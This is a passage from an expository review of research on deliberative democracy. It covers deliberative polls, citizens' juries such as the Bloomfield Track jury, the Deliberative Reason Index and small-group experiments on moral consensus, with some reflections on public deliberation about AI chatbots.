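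The share of people whose rankings fit a single ordering rose without growing agreement on what to do. In the poll for one utility, SWEPCO, that share rose from 41 to 56 percent while first choices became more divided. Before deliberation, 69 percent of the people who named a first choice chose wind or solar power. Afterwards, 51 percent chose conservation and 29 percent chose wind or solar. Across all thirteen issues, agreement on first choices increased on only four and fell slightly on average.

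Clarified disagreement could produce this pattern, but List and colleagues acknowledge that participants might simply copy the rankings of politicians they identify with, and those rankings may already line up. Copying takes little knowledge, so the researchers compared participants who answered many factual questions correctly at the end with those who answered fewer. S rose by an average of 0.15 in the better-informed group and 0.05 in the other, which favors learning over copying. But the researchers did not assign knowledge at random, and people who follow politics closely may both score higher on the quiz and know better what politicians think.

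The Australian poll shows how S can fall while people are learning. Participants ranked a directly elected president, a president appointed by parliament, and the Queen. Before deliberation, the line-up that fit the most people had the elected president in the middle. Afterwards, it had the appointed president in the middle. First-choice support for the appointed president had risen from 69 people to 209. S counts only people whose rankings fit the most popular line-up at the time. It rose from 0.79 to 0.88 among better-informed participants but fell from 0.86 to 0.68 among the less informed, largely because many of them kept rankings that fit the old line-up.

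### Reading at home and talking in the room

Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*) built a randomized experiment into the March 2002 New Haven poll to separate the effect of the weekend from the effects of the briefing papers, conversations at home and the news.

The poll covered whether to expand, maintain or end commercial flights at the regional airport, and whether towns should share the property-tax revenue from new businesses. The researchers randomly assigned each of sixteen small groups to discuss one of these issues on Saturday morning and the other that afternoon. Everyone answered the questionnaire at recruitment, after the morning session, and at the end of the weekend. By the second questionnaire, all the participants had received the same briefing papers on both issues and had had weeks to talk about them at home, but each had deliberated on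 only one issue. The people who spent the morning on the airport were therefore the control group for tax sharing.

The table gives average opinion on tax sharing on a scale from −1 to 1. A positive number means people preferred voluntary or state-encouraged sharing to full local control.

| Group | At recruitment | After the morning session | End of the weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax sharing first (68 people) | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
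| Airport first (64 people) | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.23 |

The difference-in-differences at midday, from the unrounded figures, is

0.313 − (−0.012) = 0.325

Almost all of the movement came in the morning session. The airport group hardly moved until it discussed tax sharing, and then rose by 0.32. Single-peakedness followed the same pattern. Over the first interval, S for tax sharing rose from 0.47 to 0.78 among those who discussed it, and from 0.56 to 0.63 among those who did not. After the second group discussed it, that group's score rose to 0.84. This is the best evidence that deliberation, not just the passage of time, brings rankings closer to a common ordering.

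The airport results were different. By midday, support for expanding flights over ending them had fallen by 0.17 in the group that had discussed the airport and by 0.09 in the group that had not. A difference that small could easily be chance. Farrar and colleagues think that most of the change came from reading and talking at home before the weekend. Local news could also explain the change, since both groups saw the same coverage. In the previous year, the region's main newspaper had run 74 articles on airport expansion and had mentioned tax sharing seven times, so most people probably already had a view on the airport.

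In the tax-sharing experiment, sending people balanced information had little effect by itself. The experiment does not separate the effects of information and discussion within the sessions, because each session combined small-group discussion with questions to a panel of experts. People also learned a lot in the sessions. The share of correct answers to two factual questions about tax sharing rose from 24 to 64 percent in the group that discussed it and from 27 to 34 percent in the other group. The experts, the neighbors, or both may have persuaded people. Researchers came closer to separating information from discussion in a citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, the Australian road in Niemeyer and Dryzek's example, because they also measured opinion after an information phase.

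Only 133 of the 1,032 people interviewed at the start attended. A third of the participants had been to graduate school, compared with 22 percent of those who did not attend. The comparison between the two randomly assigned groups is fair, but people who turned down the invitation might have responded differently.

### The distance between the parties

America in One Room tested deliberation on questions about which many Americans have firm opinions, whereas few people in New Haven had firm opinions about tax sharing. In September 2019, 523 registered voters from around the country discussed the economy, the environment, immigration, health care and foreign policy. According to *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, from the Stanford research center CDDRL, they gave their views on 47 proposals in a survey that a control group of 844 voters also took. Democrats and Republicans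 were extremely far apart on 26 of the proposals before deliberating.

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, measured partisan distance as the gap between the two parties' average positions. The gap narrowed on 22 of the 26 proposals, and the change was statistically significant on 19 of those. Sunstein's law would not lead us to expect this narrowing, and the result also differs from New Haven, where deliberation had little effect on opinions about the airport, a well-known issue. The contrast may arise because many partisans had heard a great deal about these proposals, but mostly from their own side. Fishkin and colleagues add that people reason more accurately when they expect to explain themselves to others and believe that their views will count.

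The gap between parties can narrow even as individual opinions spread further apart. Suppose three Democrats rate a proposal 7, 8 and 9 and three Republicans rate it 2, 3 and 4. After discussion, the Democrats rate it 4, 7 and 10 and the Republicans 1, 4 and 7. The gap between the party averages has fallen from 5 points to 3, but the standard deviation across all six people has risen from 2.6 to 2.9. Party membership also predicts opinion less well than it did before the discussion.

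Both parties can also change their views without narrowing the gap between them. A second national poll, held online in 2021 with 962 participants and 661 controls, covered climate and energy. Opinion changed significantly on 66 of 72 proposals, almost always toward doing more about climate change, and generally in the same direction in both parties. A uniform shift like this narrows the partisan gap only if one party moves further than the other. On some questions, however, people moved toward the other party's usual position. A majority of Republicans came to support serious action on greenhouse gases, and Democrats became more favorable to new nuclear plants.

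At America in One Room, participants also came to dislike the opposing party less. The organizers credit the empathy that developed as people learned how a policy would affect others in the room. The gap could therefore have narrowed for two reasons. A Republican who hears an immigrant describe her situation may learn what a deportation policy does, which changes an empirical belief and then perhaps a judgment. He may also like her and want to compromise. Researchers cannot tell from ratings of the proposals which of these happened.

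The change may not have lasted. In *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), PolicyEd reports that participants moderated their views in the short run and asks readers why they "ultimately went back to their old views". A change based on good reasons should last longer than one based on a weekend's goodwill, but a year of partisan news could weaken either.

### Mixed groups and like-minded groups

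The evidence for group polarization in political discussion comes largely from events unlike deliberative polls. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie recruited about sixty people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. In groups of about six, all from the same city, participants discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and tried to reach a joint decision. They also gave their opinions privately before and after the discussion.

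On all three issues, the Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Opinions became more alike within the groups and further apart between the two cities.

Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, tested for three effects in 21 deliberative polls. They treated each small group's discussion of each issue as one case, for a total of 2,601 cases. Homogenization means the spread of opinion in a group falls. Polarization means the group's average moves toward the nearer end of the scale, for example from 6 to 7 out of 10. Domination means the average moves toward the views of socially advantaged members. None of the three was strong or routine. Opinions within groups became slightly more alike, and group averages tended, if anything, to move toward the middle.

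The organizers in Colorado put like-minded people together, whereas deliberative polls assign people to groups at random. The polls' briefing papers also supply opposing arguments when a group happens to lean one way.

The task was also different. A group that has to reach a joint decision puts pressure on anyone who holds out, which could explain why opinions in Colorado became more alike. Groups in a deliberative poll only have to agree on which questions to ask the experts. Their moderators try to stop anyone from dominating, and don't steer people toward or away from consensus.

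The two designs differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters most. The Finnish experiment on immigration is more informative here because it kept the groups like-minded and changed the rules. Its result suggests that rules and moderation can prevent polarization even in like-minded groups, at least on that issue.

Luskin and colleagues call these effects distortions because the effects might move people away from their "full-consideration" attitudes, the ones they would hold with unlimited information and time to reflect. Nobody can observe those attitudes, so the study shows only that small groups do not usually push opinion in any of the three suspect directions, not that opinion improves.

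### Whether people change places

Averages and spreads both miss one kind of change. Suppose the five people who began at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 end, in the same order, at 4, 2, 5, 8 and 6. The mean and the standard deviation are exactly what they were, but the first two people have swapped places and so have the last two. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, call this opinion mixing and measure it with Kendall's τ. For every pair of people, they check whether the one who gave the higher rating before still does so afterwards. Then

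τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs

In the example, 8 of the 10 pairs keep their order and 2 reverse, so τ is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. If everyone moves up by two points, or halfway toward the average, no pair reverses and τ is 1. Goyal and colleagues argue that a low τ is a sign that people have reconsidered, because conformity alone would tend to move everyone toward the middle without changing their order.

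Researchers measured mixing in two Meta-sponsored online polls about technology. The 2022 poll covered bullying and harassment in the metaverse, the company's name for shared virtual worlds. It had 6,342 participants in 32 countries and a control group of 6,101. The 2023 poll covered generative AI and had 1,529 participants and 1,094 controls.

| | 2022 participants | 2022 controls | 2023 participants | 2023 controls |
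|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median τ | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Share of pairs that reversed | 38% | 35% | 34% | 31% |
| Median change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which variance rose | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |

Deliberation increased mixing on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of 44 in 2023, but the effect was small. The second row of the table shows the share of pairs that reverse, which is (1 − τ)/2. In the control groups, about a third of pairs changed order without any deliberation, and deliberation added only about 3 percentage points. Most of the reshuffling probably comes from people answering survey questions inconsistently. The extra 3 points may reflect reconsideration, as Goyal and colleagues think. The discussion may also have left some people less sure of their views, so they answered more erratically.

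The results for variance (the square of the standard deviation) show that a poll without a control group can be misleading. In the control group, who only filled in the survey twice, opinions converged on nearly every question. In 2022 the typical fall in variance was larger in the control group than among the participants, which suggests that deliberation weakened the convergence. A researcher who had looked only at the participants would have concluded that deliberation caused it. In 2023 deliberation strengthened the convergence. Goyal and colleagues also mention a review of eighty papers on deliberation and polarization, of which roughly half reported an increase in polarization and half a decrease.

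To study the effect of arguments, Goyal and colleagues used a third poll, *Shaping Our Future*, in which 617 people connected with American colleges discussed eight proposals in 2021, including a wealth tax and electing the president by popular vote. Language models rated 6,232 statements from the transcripts on whether the speaker supported the proposal (on a scale from 0 to 2), whether the statement gave examples or anecdotes as justification, and whether it added anything new.

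Groups moved toward the side their members had argued for. Where the average statement was half a point more supportive, opinion rose by an extra 0.8 points out of 10. The link was stronger where speakers justified their positions more. It also held among people who had said nothing on the proposal, who made up 28 percent of a group on average, so listening may be enough to change someone's mind.

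Novelty made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence against the persuasive-arguments explanation of group polarization, which depends on new arguments. But the estimate is imprecise, and the true effect of novelty could be nearly as large as that of justification. The poll also had no control group or random assignment of good and bad arguments to groups. If the briefing papers had already persuaded most of a group, its members would speak for the proposal and rate it higher afterwards, even if none of them had persuaded another.

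### What a policy question mixes together

All of these results come from answers to policy questions, which can combine wants, empirical beliefs and judgments. New Haven participants rated the statement "My town should maintain local control over all of its tax revenues". A resident of a wealthy suburb may agree because he wants a low tax bill, because he believes state law forbids sharing tax revenue, or because he thinks a town has a right to what it raises. State law allows sharing, a fact the quiz tested. If he learns this, he may lower his rating without changing what he wants or what he thinks is fair.

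The Texas polls came closest to separating these components, since participants in three of them ranked goals as well as policies. In the SWEPCO poll, the number of people who ranked "using renewable resources" first fell from 83 to 37, while the number who ranked avoiding dependence on any one resource first rose from 34 to 104. So deliberation changed people's goals as well as their views on how to reach them. But both of these goals are partly means to other ends, such as clean air or a reliable supply, and a person may drop one after learning that it serves those ends badly. The polls also asked for participants' judgments about what a utility should aim for, not what they wanted for their own homes.

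Farrar and colleagues suggest another way to tell what deliberation has changed. Discussion might help people see which policy serves their own interests and values, or it might lead them to give more weight to the public interest. Characteristics such as income and place of residence, which roughly indicate a person's interests, should predict opinions better after deliberation in the first case and worse in the second. Farrar and colleagues report no such test for New Haven, and its result would be hard to interpret because, as Elster observed, people tend to sincerely believe in theories that favor their own group. A wealthy suburb's residents could therefore become more united behind local control after a discussion even if each is honestly judging what is fair.

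## Case studies of citizens' juries and the structure of disagreement

Researchers who test for clarified disagreement by comparing participants in pairs need each person to rate a set of statements about values and facts, and separately rank the policy options, both before and after deliberation. Most of this work comes from citizens' juries and similar forums, in which a small group of ordinary people spends several days on one issue.

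### The Bloomfield Track jury

Niemeyer and Dryzek demonstrated the method on the Bloomfield Track, a road in northeastern Australia that only four-wheel-drive vehicles can use. It runs through the Daintree rainforest, a World Heritage area, to isolated communities at its northern end. Campaigners on both sides had chosen claims that aroused strong feelings. Opponents said that soil washing off the road was killing the coral reefs below, and supporters said that remote communities depended on the road.

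In 2000, twelve citizens spent four days considering what should happen to the Track. They began by setting their own rules for the discussion. Before and after deliberating, each juror sorted 42 statements on a scale from −4 (most disagree) to 4 (most agree) and ranked five options. The researchers had taken the statements from interviews, news coverage and parliamentary reports.

| Option | Ranked first, before | Ranked first, after | Ranked last, before | Ranked last, after |
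|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pave the road | 2 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Upgrade it with gravel | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Stabilize the steep slopes | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave it as it is | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Close it and restore the land | 2 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Seven of the twelve jurors ranked closure last at the start. Four days later, seven ranked it first and nobody ranked it last. The average ratings of four statements show some of the reasons for this change.

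| Statement, shortened | What it mainly expresses | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erosion from the Track is permanently damaging the reefs | Empirical belief | 1.40 | −0.80 |
| The Track is important for quick access to remote areas | Belief and value | 0.50 | −0.67 |
| No development should be permitted in World Heritage areas | Judgment | 0.92 | 1.92 |
| There is little point in closing the Track now that it exists | Judgment | 0.58 | −1.58 |

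The jurors stopped believing that the Track was destroying the reef and worried instead that it would open the rainforest to housing and business. They also considered that an existing inland route could serve the same communities. They came to see the Track as useful mainly for tourists, who they thought would enjoy it less if it were paved.

The jurors' basic values hardly changed. According to Niemeyer and Dryzek, who also analyzed the discussions and interviewed the jurors afterwards, none of the jurors' outlooks was hostile to the environment or to the local community, before or after the deliberation. At the start, jurors widely assumed that helping one meant harming the other, but by the end more of them thought it was possible to help both. The jury therefore changed its judgment about the road largely because its beliefs changed.

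Niemeyer and Dryzek identified four recurring outlooks through a statistical analysis of the sorted statements. Eleven of the twelve jurors already agreed substantially with the most conservationist outlook at the start, yet few favored closure. Six also agreed with an anxious outlook that took both campaigns' claims seriously and hoped that a better road would save the reef while preserving access, but no juror agreed substantially with it after deliberation. Niemeyer and Dryzek conclude that the campaigns had kept jurors from acting on concerns they already had. But they also adjusted the four outlooks to match jurors' policy choices as closely as possible, so some of the fit between outlook and choice comes from the analysis itself.

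### How much changed before the discussion

Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) found in *When Does Deliberation Begin?* that the jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion. They attribute much of this to "deliberation within", in which a person weighs considerations in her own head.

In New Haven, by contrast, people who had only read about tax sharing at home barely changed their views. The two results are compatible. The jurors had given up four days and knew they would have to discuss the road with the others, so they had more reason to think hard than people who had only been sent briefing papers. The jury had no control group, and the information always came before the discussion. If discussion had come first, it might have caused most of the change.

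In *Talking it out with others vs. deliberation within*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the psychologist Hugo Mercier defend discussion with the argumentative theory of reasoning, which holds that people evolved to reason in order to persuade others and to assess what others tell them. Someone thinking alone mostly finds support for what she already believes, whereas other people point out what she has missed. The Bloomfield result fits this theory poorly, because the jurors changed their minds most before the formal discussion. But balanced information also presents opposing arguments, so it may have shown the jurors some of what they had missed, as other people would in a discussion.

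The finding matters for public deliberation on AI because organizers often assume that discussion is what changes participants' views. If information causes most of the change, people might reach similar judgments about chatbots by studying the same evidence on their own, and far more of them could take part. But they would not learn what chatbots mean to someone whose life is unlike theirs unless the organizers included such accounts in the evidence.

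### From pairs of people to an index

Researchers plot each pair of participants as one point on a graph to see whether reasons and choices match. The horizontal position is the correlation between the two people's ratings of the statements, and the vertical position is the correlation between their rankings of the options. Both run from −1 for opposite answers to 1 for identical ones. If the two correlations are equal, the point falls on the diagonal, which means the pair agrees about what to do exactly as much as about the reasons. A point can fall there whether the two people agree or disagree about nearly everything.

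Intersubjective consistency is the closeness of a pair to this line. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, combine the distances of all the pairs into the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI). Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, writes the calculation as a formula, which in simpler notation is

DRI = 1 − (2 / N) × Σ |r − q|

Here r is a pair's correlation on the statements and q is its correlation on the options. The vertical bars give the size of the gap between them, and Σ adds up the gaps for all the pairs. N is the number of pairs, which is n(n − 1)/2 for n people, or 66 for the twelve jurors. A group scores 1 if every gap is zero, and 0 if the average gap is one half. Flechtner gives −1 as the lowest possible score, but two people with identical reasons and opposite rankings have a gap of 2 and would score −3.

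Take the jurors whom Niemeyer and Dryzek label C and E.

| Option | C before | E before | C after | E after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pave | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Upgrade | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Stabilize | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Leave | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Close | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

For five options, q is 1 minus one twentieth of the sum of the squared differences in rank. Before deliberation, the differences are 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1, so the squares sum to 22 and q is −0.10. Afterwards, they are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 3, the squares sum to 12, and q is 0.40. Niemeyer and Dryzek do not give r for individual pairs, so the jury's averages, 0.45 before and 0.52 after, can stand in for it here. The pair's scores are then

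Before: 1 − 2 × |0.45 − (−0.10)| = −0.10

After: 1 − 2 × |0.52 − 0.40| = 0.76

C and E still disagree about closing the road, which C ranks first and E fourth. But they now disagree about the options roughly as much as about the reasons.

Jurors A and B also started with a q of −0.10, but they ended with identical rankings, so their q rose to 1. With the same stand-in values for r, their score rises only from −0.10 to 0.04, because they now agree far more about what to do than about why, and that gap lowers the score.

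For the whole jury, it rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Niemeyer and Dryzek's earlier measure, the correlation between r and q across the 66 pairs, rose from −0.12 to 0.75. The jurors already agreed fairly well about the reasons at the start, and their average agreement on the statements rose only from 0.45 to 0.52. Their average agreement on the options rose much more, from 0.13 to 0.72. The best-known case in research on clarified disagreement is therefore at least as much a case of converging judgments.

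### What nineteen forums show

Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the index for 19 forums in Western countries, on subjects such as biobanks, genome editing, energy and a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The index rose in 16 of them. The average change was 0.14, or 0.11 in a statistical model that allows for differences between forums. The Bloomfield jury's rise of 0.56 was by far the largest.

Most of these groups did not converge as the Bloomfield jury did. Flechtner compared 407 people's answers, on statements and options together, in twelve citizens' assemblies, including some of the same forums. The average distance between two participants fell by only about 6 percent, from 18.8 to 17.6, while the index rose by about 0.10, meaning that people's choices matched their reasons better. This is the best evidence that forums clarify disagreement more than they reduce it, although Flechtner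 reports no control groups for either change.

The forums differed in how much effort they put into group building, the activities that prepare people to deliberate together. Niemeyer and colleagues distinguish five levels. The averages in this table come from their results for each forum.

| Group building at the start | Forums | Average change in DRI |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | 1 | −0.13 |
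| Formal introductions | 3 | 0.04 |
| Organizers explain the norms of deliberation | 4 | 0.13 |
| Participants work out their own rules | 10 | 0.20 |
| Own rules plus mindfulness training | 1 | 0.24 |

Niemeyer and colleagues think people who write their own rules trust one another more and listen more carefully. The pattern is regular, but the highest and lowest levels of group building have only one forum each. Organizers who put effort into group building may also put more effort into everything else.

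A direct comparison comes from Uppsala, Sweden, where two groups discussed policy on begging and answered the same survey. The index rose by 0.24 in the group that wrote its own rules and received mindfulness training, and by 0.19 in the group that only heard the norms explained. A difference of 0.05 between groups of 26 and 22 people is weak support for a claim this important.

Group building seemed to matter most for complex issues, meaning those with a broad remit, technical content or a wide geographical reach. Niemeyer and colleagues rate complexity from 1 to 4. In their model, an extra level of group building is associated with almost no change in score at complexity 1, but with an increase of about 0.10 at complexity 3, the rating most of the forums had. Questions about how AI systems should behave would probably rate at least 3.

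They also expected that a link to a real decision might do harm, because people who can influence policy have a reason to argue tactically. On simpler issues, forums with more influence had higher scores. Above a complexity of about 3, the relationship reversed, though the difference was reliable only between the most and least influential forums. In a forum on climate change, committed skeptics behaved tactically when decision-makers attended, then left once they saw they would not prevail. The group's score improved after they left, so interpreting a rise in the index requires checking whether any participants dropped out.

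Longer forums did not score higher, and participants' age, gender and education made little difference. But the full model estimates the effects of four forum features and two interactions from only 16 forums, so a few more could change these results.

Of the studies behind these forums, two had control groups. In Uppsala, the control group's score fell from 0.40 to 0.28. The difference-in-differences for the group with the most group building is

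(0.67 − 0.43) − (0.28 − 0.40) = 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.36

For a jury on genome editing, the estimate is 0.13 − 0.02 = 0.11. Both results favor deliberation, but a third of the Uppsala estimate comes from the fall in the control group. That fall is probably noise, because those 20 people had done nothing between the surveys that should have made them reason worse. It is about as large as the average gain from deliberation. Missing answers add uncertainty. In Fremantle, for example, the analysis covers only 41 of the 165 participants.

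### What else could raise the score

The index depends on which statements the researchers choose. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) stresses that the lists must not leave out any participant's considerations or options. Suppose a jury on companion chatbots rates twenty statements about privacy and deception but none about loneliness. A widower who supports the chatbots because they keep him company may agree with a privacy campaigner on all twenty statements and still rank the options differently. The index would count this as inconsistency, although his reasoning is sound. If the discussion then led him to think about chatbots only in terms of privacy, the score would rise.

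Some statements also nearly restate an option. A juror who agrees that there is little point in closing the Track is unlikely to rank closure first. If r partly measures the same opinion as q, some consistency between them is automatic. This overlap cannot explain the whole Bloomfield result, since the jurors sorted the same statements at the start and scored about zero.

Even random answers can produce a positive score. Two random rankings of five options have an average absolute correlation of 0.42, so if the two people's ratings of the statements are uncorrelated, their expected score is 1 − 2 × 0.42 = 0.16. With ten options, the expected score would be about 0.45, because chance correlations are smaller in longer lists. A score of 0.4 could therefore show some consistency in a forum that ranked five options and none in a forum that ranked ten. Only changes within a forum are safe to interpret.

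Francesco Veri, who helped develop the index, studied the problem in *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index* (Veri, 2026). In his simulations, groups answering at random scored 0.39 with 30 people and 0.68 with 100. Those figures do not apply directly to the 19 forums, because he correlated statements with options across respondents instead of comparing people in pairs. His correction gives less credit when both correlations are below 0.2 in absolute value, which lowers the random scores to 0.13 and −0.09. It made little difference to the results of five real Swiss forums. In Winterthur, for example, the gain was 0.33 with the original index and 0.30 with the corrected one. *deliberr* (Umbelino and Veri, 2026), a software package for calculating the index, also includes a test of whether the match between reasons and choices is likely to be due to chance.

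Group pressure is a less serious worry. Niemeyer and colleagues argue that conformity should lower the index, because people would copy one another's choices without adopting the reasons, much as in the calculation for A and B. If people copied the reasons too, the index would rise. But in the Uppsala forums, the points for pairs who still disagreed about both choices and reasons also moved toward the diagonal, which copying would not produce.

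It is harder to rule out that participants merely learn which phrases go with which policy. A juror might notice that people who want the road closed talk about World Heritage and people who want it open talk about access. She could then match her answers to her side's vocabulary without being able to explain the connection. Deliberative-poll participants might similarly copy politicians' rankings. Niemeyer and colleagues accept that people could absorb an expert's framework in this way, but they think it unlikely when speakers disagree, and they found no sign of it in their data. They also see nothing wrong with adopting such a framework after reflection.

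Niemeyer and Dryzek considered a related objection, that the jurors had no real opinions at first and any serious thought would have made their answers more orderly. To test it, they sorted pairs of jurors into those where both held the conservationist outlook, those where neither did, and mixed pairs. Before deliberation, the correlation between r and q was 0.26 in the first group, 0.18 in the second, and −0.27 among the mixed pairs. After deliberation, the correlation among the mixed pairs rose to 0.75. Niemeyer and Dryzek infer that each camp already had a coherent view and that deliberation taught the two camps to reason about the issue in the same terms. The inference is plausible, but correlations of 0.26 and 0.18, from 21 and 10 pairs, could easily arise by chance.

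The index also cannot show whether jurors' reasons changed their choices or the reverse, because the formula gives the same result if r and q are swapped. A juror who settles on closure first and then adopts whatever beliefs support it raises the score as much as one who starts from the evidence. In the Bloomfield case, the interviews and recorded discussions help distinguish the two. In a large forum with only questionnaires, researchers could ask participants to explain an opponent's ranking in their own words, or to apply their reasons to an option nobody had discussed. Participants who have learned only the vocabulary should do badly at both tasks.

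### Uses of the index on AI

Recent work with the index involves AI, but mostly with language models as participants. Flechtner had groups of models discuss the topics of human assemblies, such as the Fremantle bridge, and compared their scores with those of the original participants. This tests whether models deliberate as people do, not how people's views on AI change.

A jury on chatbots could use the same method and also separate preferences from judgments, which the existing forums did not do. Its members would rate statements such as "most users can tell when they are talking to a machine" and "being deceived is harmful even if nobody finds out". They would then rank the same set of chatbots twice, first by how much they would like to use each one and then by how strongly they believe a company should be allowed to offer it. If discussion mainly clarifies judgments, the match between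 reasons and rankings should improve for the second ranking and could stay the same for the first. A control group would also need to complete both rankings, because being asked about each may be enough to make people separate their wants from their judgments.

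## Group experiments on moral and factual judgments

A citizens' jury discusses facts, values and policy options together, so it is hard to tell which of these views the discussion changed. Psychologists can avoid this problem by giving small groups one kind of question at a time. They can also require a group answer and then ask each member again in private, which shows whether people who agreed in public had changed their minds.

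### When a group can recognize the right answer

In *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks*, the psychologists Laughlin and Ellis (1986) placed group tasks on a scale from intellective to judgmental. In an intellective task, such as an algebra problem, someone who has the right answer can demonstrate that it is right. A judgmental task asks for a moral or aesthetic opinion and has no answer that can be shown to be correct. Judgmental tasks include matters of taste, so a liking for chatty chatbots falls at the same end of the scale as the view that chatbots ought to identify themselves.

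An answer is demonstrable under four conditions: the group's members share a system of concepts, such as arithmetic; they have enough information; those who are wrong can recognize the right answer when they see it; and whoever has the right answer has the ability, willingness and time to explain it. Many factual questions don't meet all four. For example, the question of whether companion chatbots make people lonelier has a true answer, but a deliberating group usually lacks the information to demonstrate it.

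Demonstrability determines how many members must have the right answer before the group adopts it. Suppose five people each have a 30 percent chance of solving a problem alone.

| Members who must have the right answer | Chance that the group gets it right |
|---|---|
| One | 83% |
| Two | 47% |
| Three (a majority) | 16% |

The first figure is 1 − 0.7⁵, the chance that at least one of the five solves the problem. Laughlin and Ellis found that on mathematical problems, one correct member was generally enough for the group to answer correctly.

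When a correct answer is harder to demonstrate, the member who has it may need an ally. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared four-person groups with four people working separately on problems that required them to infer a rule from examples. The groups matched the best of the four individuals at avoiding rules that did not fit the evidence, but were only about as good as the second-best at finding correct rules. So the groups made full use of their members' ability to spot errors, but sometimes passed over a correct idea.

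Group members also learn most from problems with demonstrable answers. Researchers often assume that members who solve a problem correctly show the others how, but Aramovich and Larson (2013) point out in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups* that researchers have rarely observed groups closely enough to check. A member who copies the answer of whoever seems good at math may improve the group's score without understanding the solution.

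### Facts and other people's positions

Psychologists call the effect of facts and arguments informational influence. Normative influence is the effect of other people's positions and expectations, as when a juror gives way because everyone else has already agreed on a figure.

Kaplan and Miller (1987), in *Group Decision Making and Normative Versus Informational Influence*, tested whether the type of issue determines which kind of influence a group uses. In a mock civil case, some juries set compensatory damages, which cover the victim's losses and are closer to an intellective question. Others set exemplary damages, which punish the defendant and depend more on moral judgment. Kaplan and Miller also varied whether the verdict had to be unanimous or only needed a majority, and recorded what the jurors said. Jurors relied more on facts and arguments when discussing compensatory damages, and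 more on one another's positions when discussing exemplary damages. They relied on positions most when they had to agree unanimously on exemplary damages.

If the same pattern holds for AI, group members would use evidence to decide how much money users lost to a deceptive chatbot, but would rely on one another's views to decide how severely to punish the company. The second discussion can still be useful because, on Cohen's epistemic view, the fact that several thoughtful people think a fine is too low is some evidence that it is. Kaplan and Miller's categories do not distinguish a juror who treats the others' views as evidence from one who only wants to avoid an argument.

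Organizers can also change the kind of influence without changing the question. In *Effectiveness of Informational and Normative Influences in Group Decision-Making*, participants exchanged notes with four other group members. The researchers had designed the notes to exert either informational or normative influence. Some instructions stressed finding the most correct decision, and others stressed consideration and harmony. Normative notes worked better when the goal was harmony, and informational notes worked better when it was accuracy.

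Niemeyer and colleagues think that members of citizens' juries listen more carefully when they trust one another. But if organizers use group building that creates trust by stressing harmony, they may also make jurors more willing to go along with the others.

### How often small groups agree about right and wrong

Small groups often agree on an answer to a moral question within minutes, even though no answer can be shown to be correct. *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan et al., 2019) reports an experiment with the audiences of two public events, 3,288 people in Buenos Aires and 582 in Vancouver.

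Participants heard short stories and privately rated how acceptable the characters' behavior was, from 0 to 10, and how confident they were in that rating. They then formed groups of three and discussed each story for up to two minutes. If they agreed on a rating, they wrote it down, and otherwise they wrote an X. The organizers told them that agreeing brought no advantage. At the end, participants in Buenos Aires privately rated the stories again.

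The Buenos Aires stories were about two siblings who have sex once, parents who smother a crying baby so that soldiers do not find and kill the whole family, an abortion in the 20th week, and researchers who delete an AI program. The program seems self-aware, says it is afraid and asks them not to delete it. Depending on the story, 34 to 56 percent of people gave one of the two most extreme ratings.

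Navajas and colleagues do not state how often groups agreed overall, but the rate can be estimated from one of their tests, in which 9,498 of 13,047 responses (about 73 percent) came from members of groups that had reached agreement. People may expect agreement to be less common. In *Polarized Moral and Political Discussions*, Niella and Hodges (2020) had pairs try to agree on how right or wrong an issue was. The pairs succeeded more often than was predicted by people who only imagined such conversations.

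Groups whose members started further apart agreed less often. Agreement was more likely when the person with the middle rating was highly confident and the two others were not. Navajas and colleagues call these confident people in the middle "confident grays". They are not rare, since 29 percent of the people who gave a rating of 5 put their confidence at 8 or more. The confidence of the member who found the behavior least acceptable clearly reduced the chance of agreement at both events, whereas the confidence of the most accepting member had a weaker effect in Buenos Aires and no detectable effect in Vancouver.

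The researchers conclude that the person with the middle opinion mediates between the other two. Groups with evenly spaced starting opinions, such as 0, 5 and 10, agreed slightly more often than groups in which two people already nearly agreed, such as 0, 9 and 10. If groups followed their majority, the second kind should agree more easily. The middle person's opinion also had more weight in the group's answer than it would have in an average of the three ratings.

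The evidence for mediation is incomplete. The middle rating is the obvious compromise, so a group might choose it even if the person who held it said nothing, and the researchers did not analyze what people said. They also had 98 students rate the same stories twice without discussion and combined them into imaginary groups of three. Imaginary groups with evenly spaced ratings also converged slightly more than the others, so part of that effect in the real groups is statistical. The middle person's confidence made no detectable difference in the imaginary groups, so its effect in the real groups is better evidence that the conversation influenced the outcome.

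### Agreement within groups, disagreement across the crowd

If these agreements had brought the whole audience closer together, its private ratings should have been less spread out afterwards. The table gives the average rating for each story in Buenos Aires, with the standard deviation in brackets.

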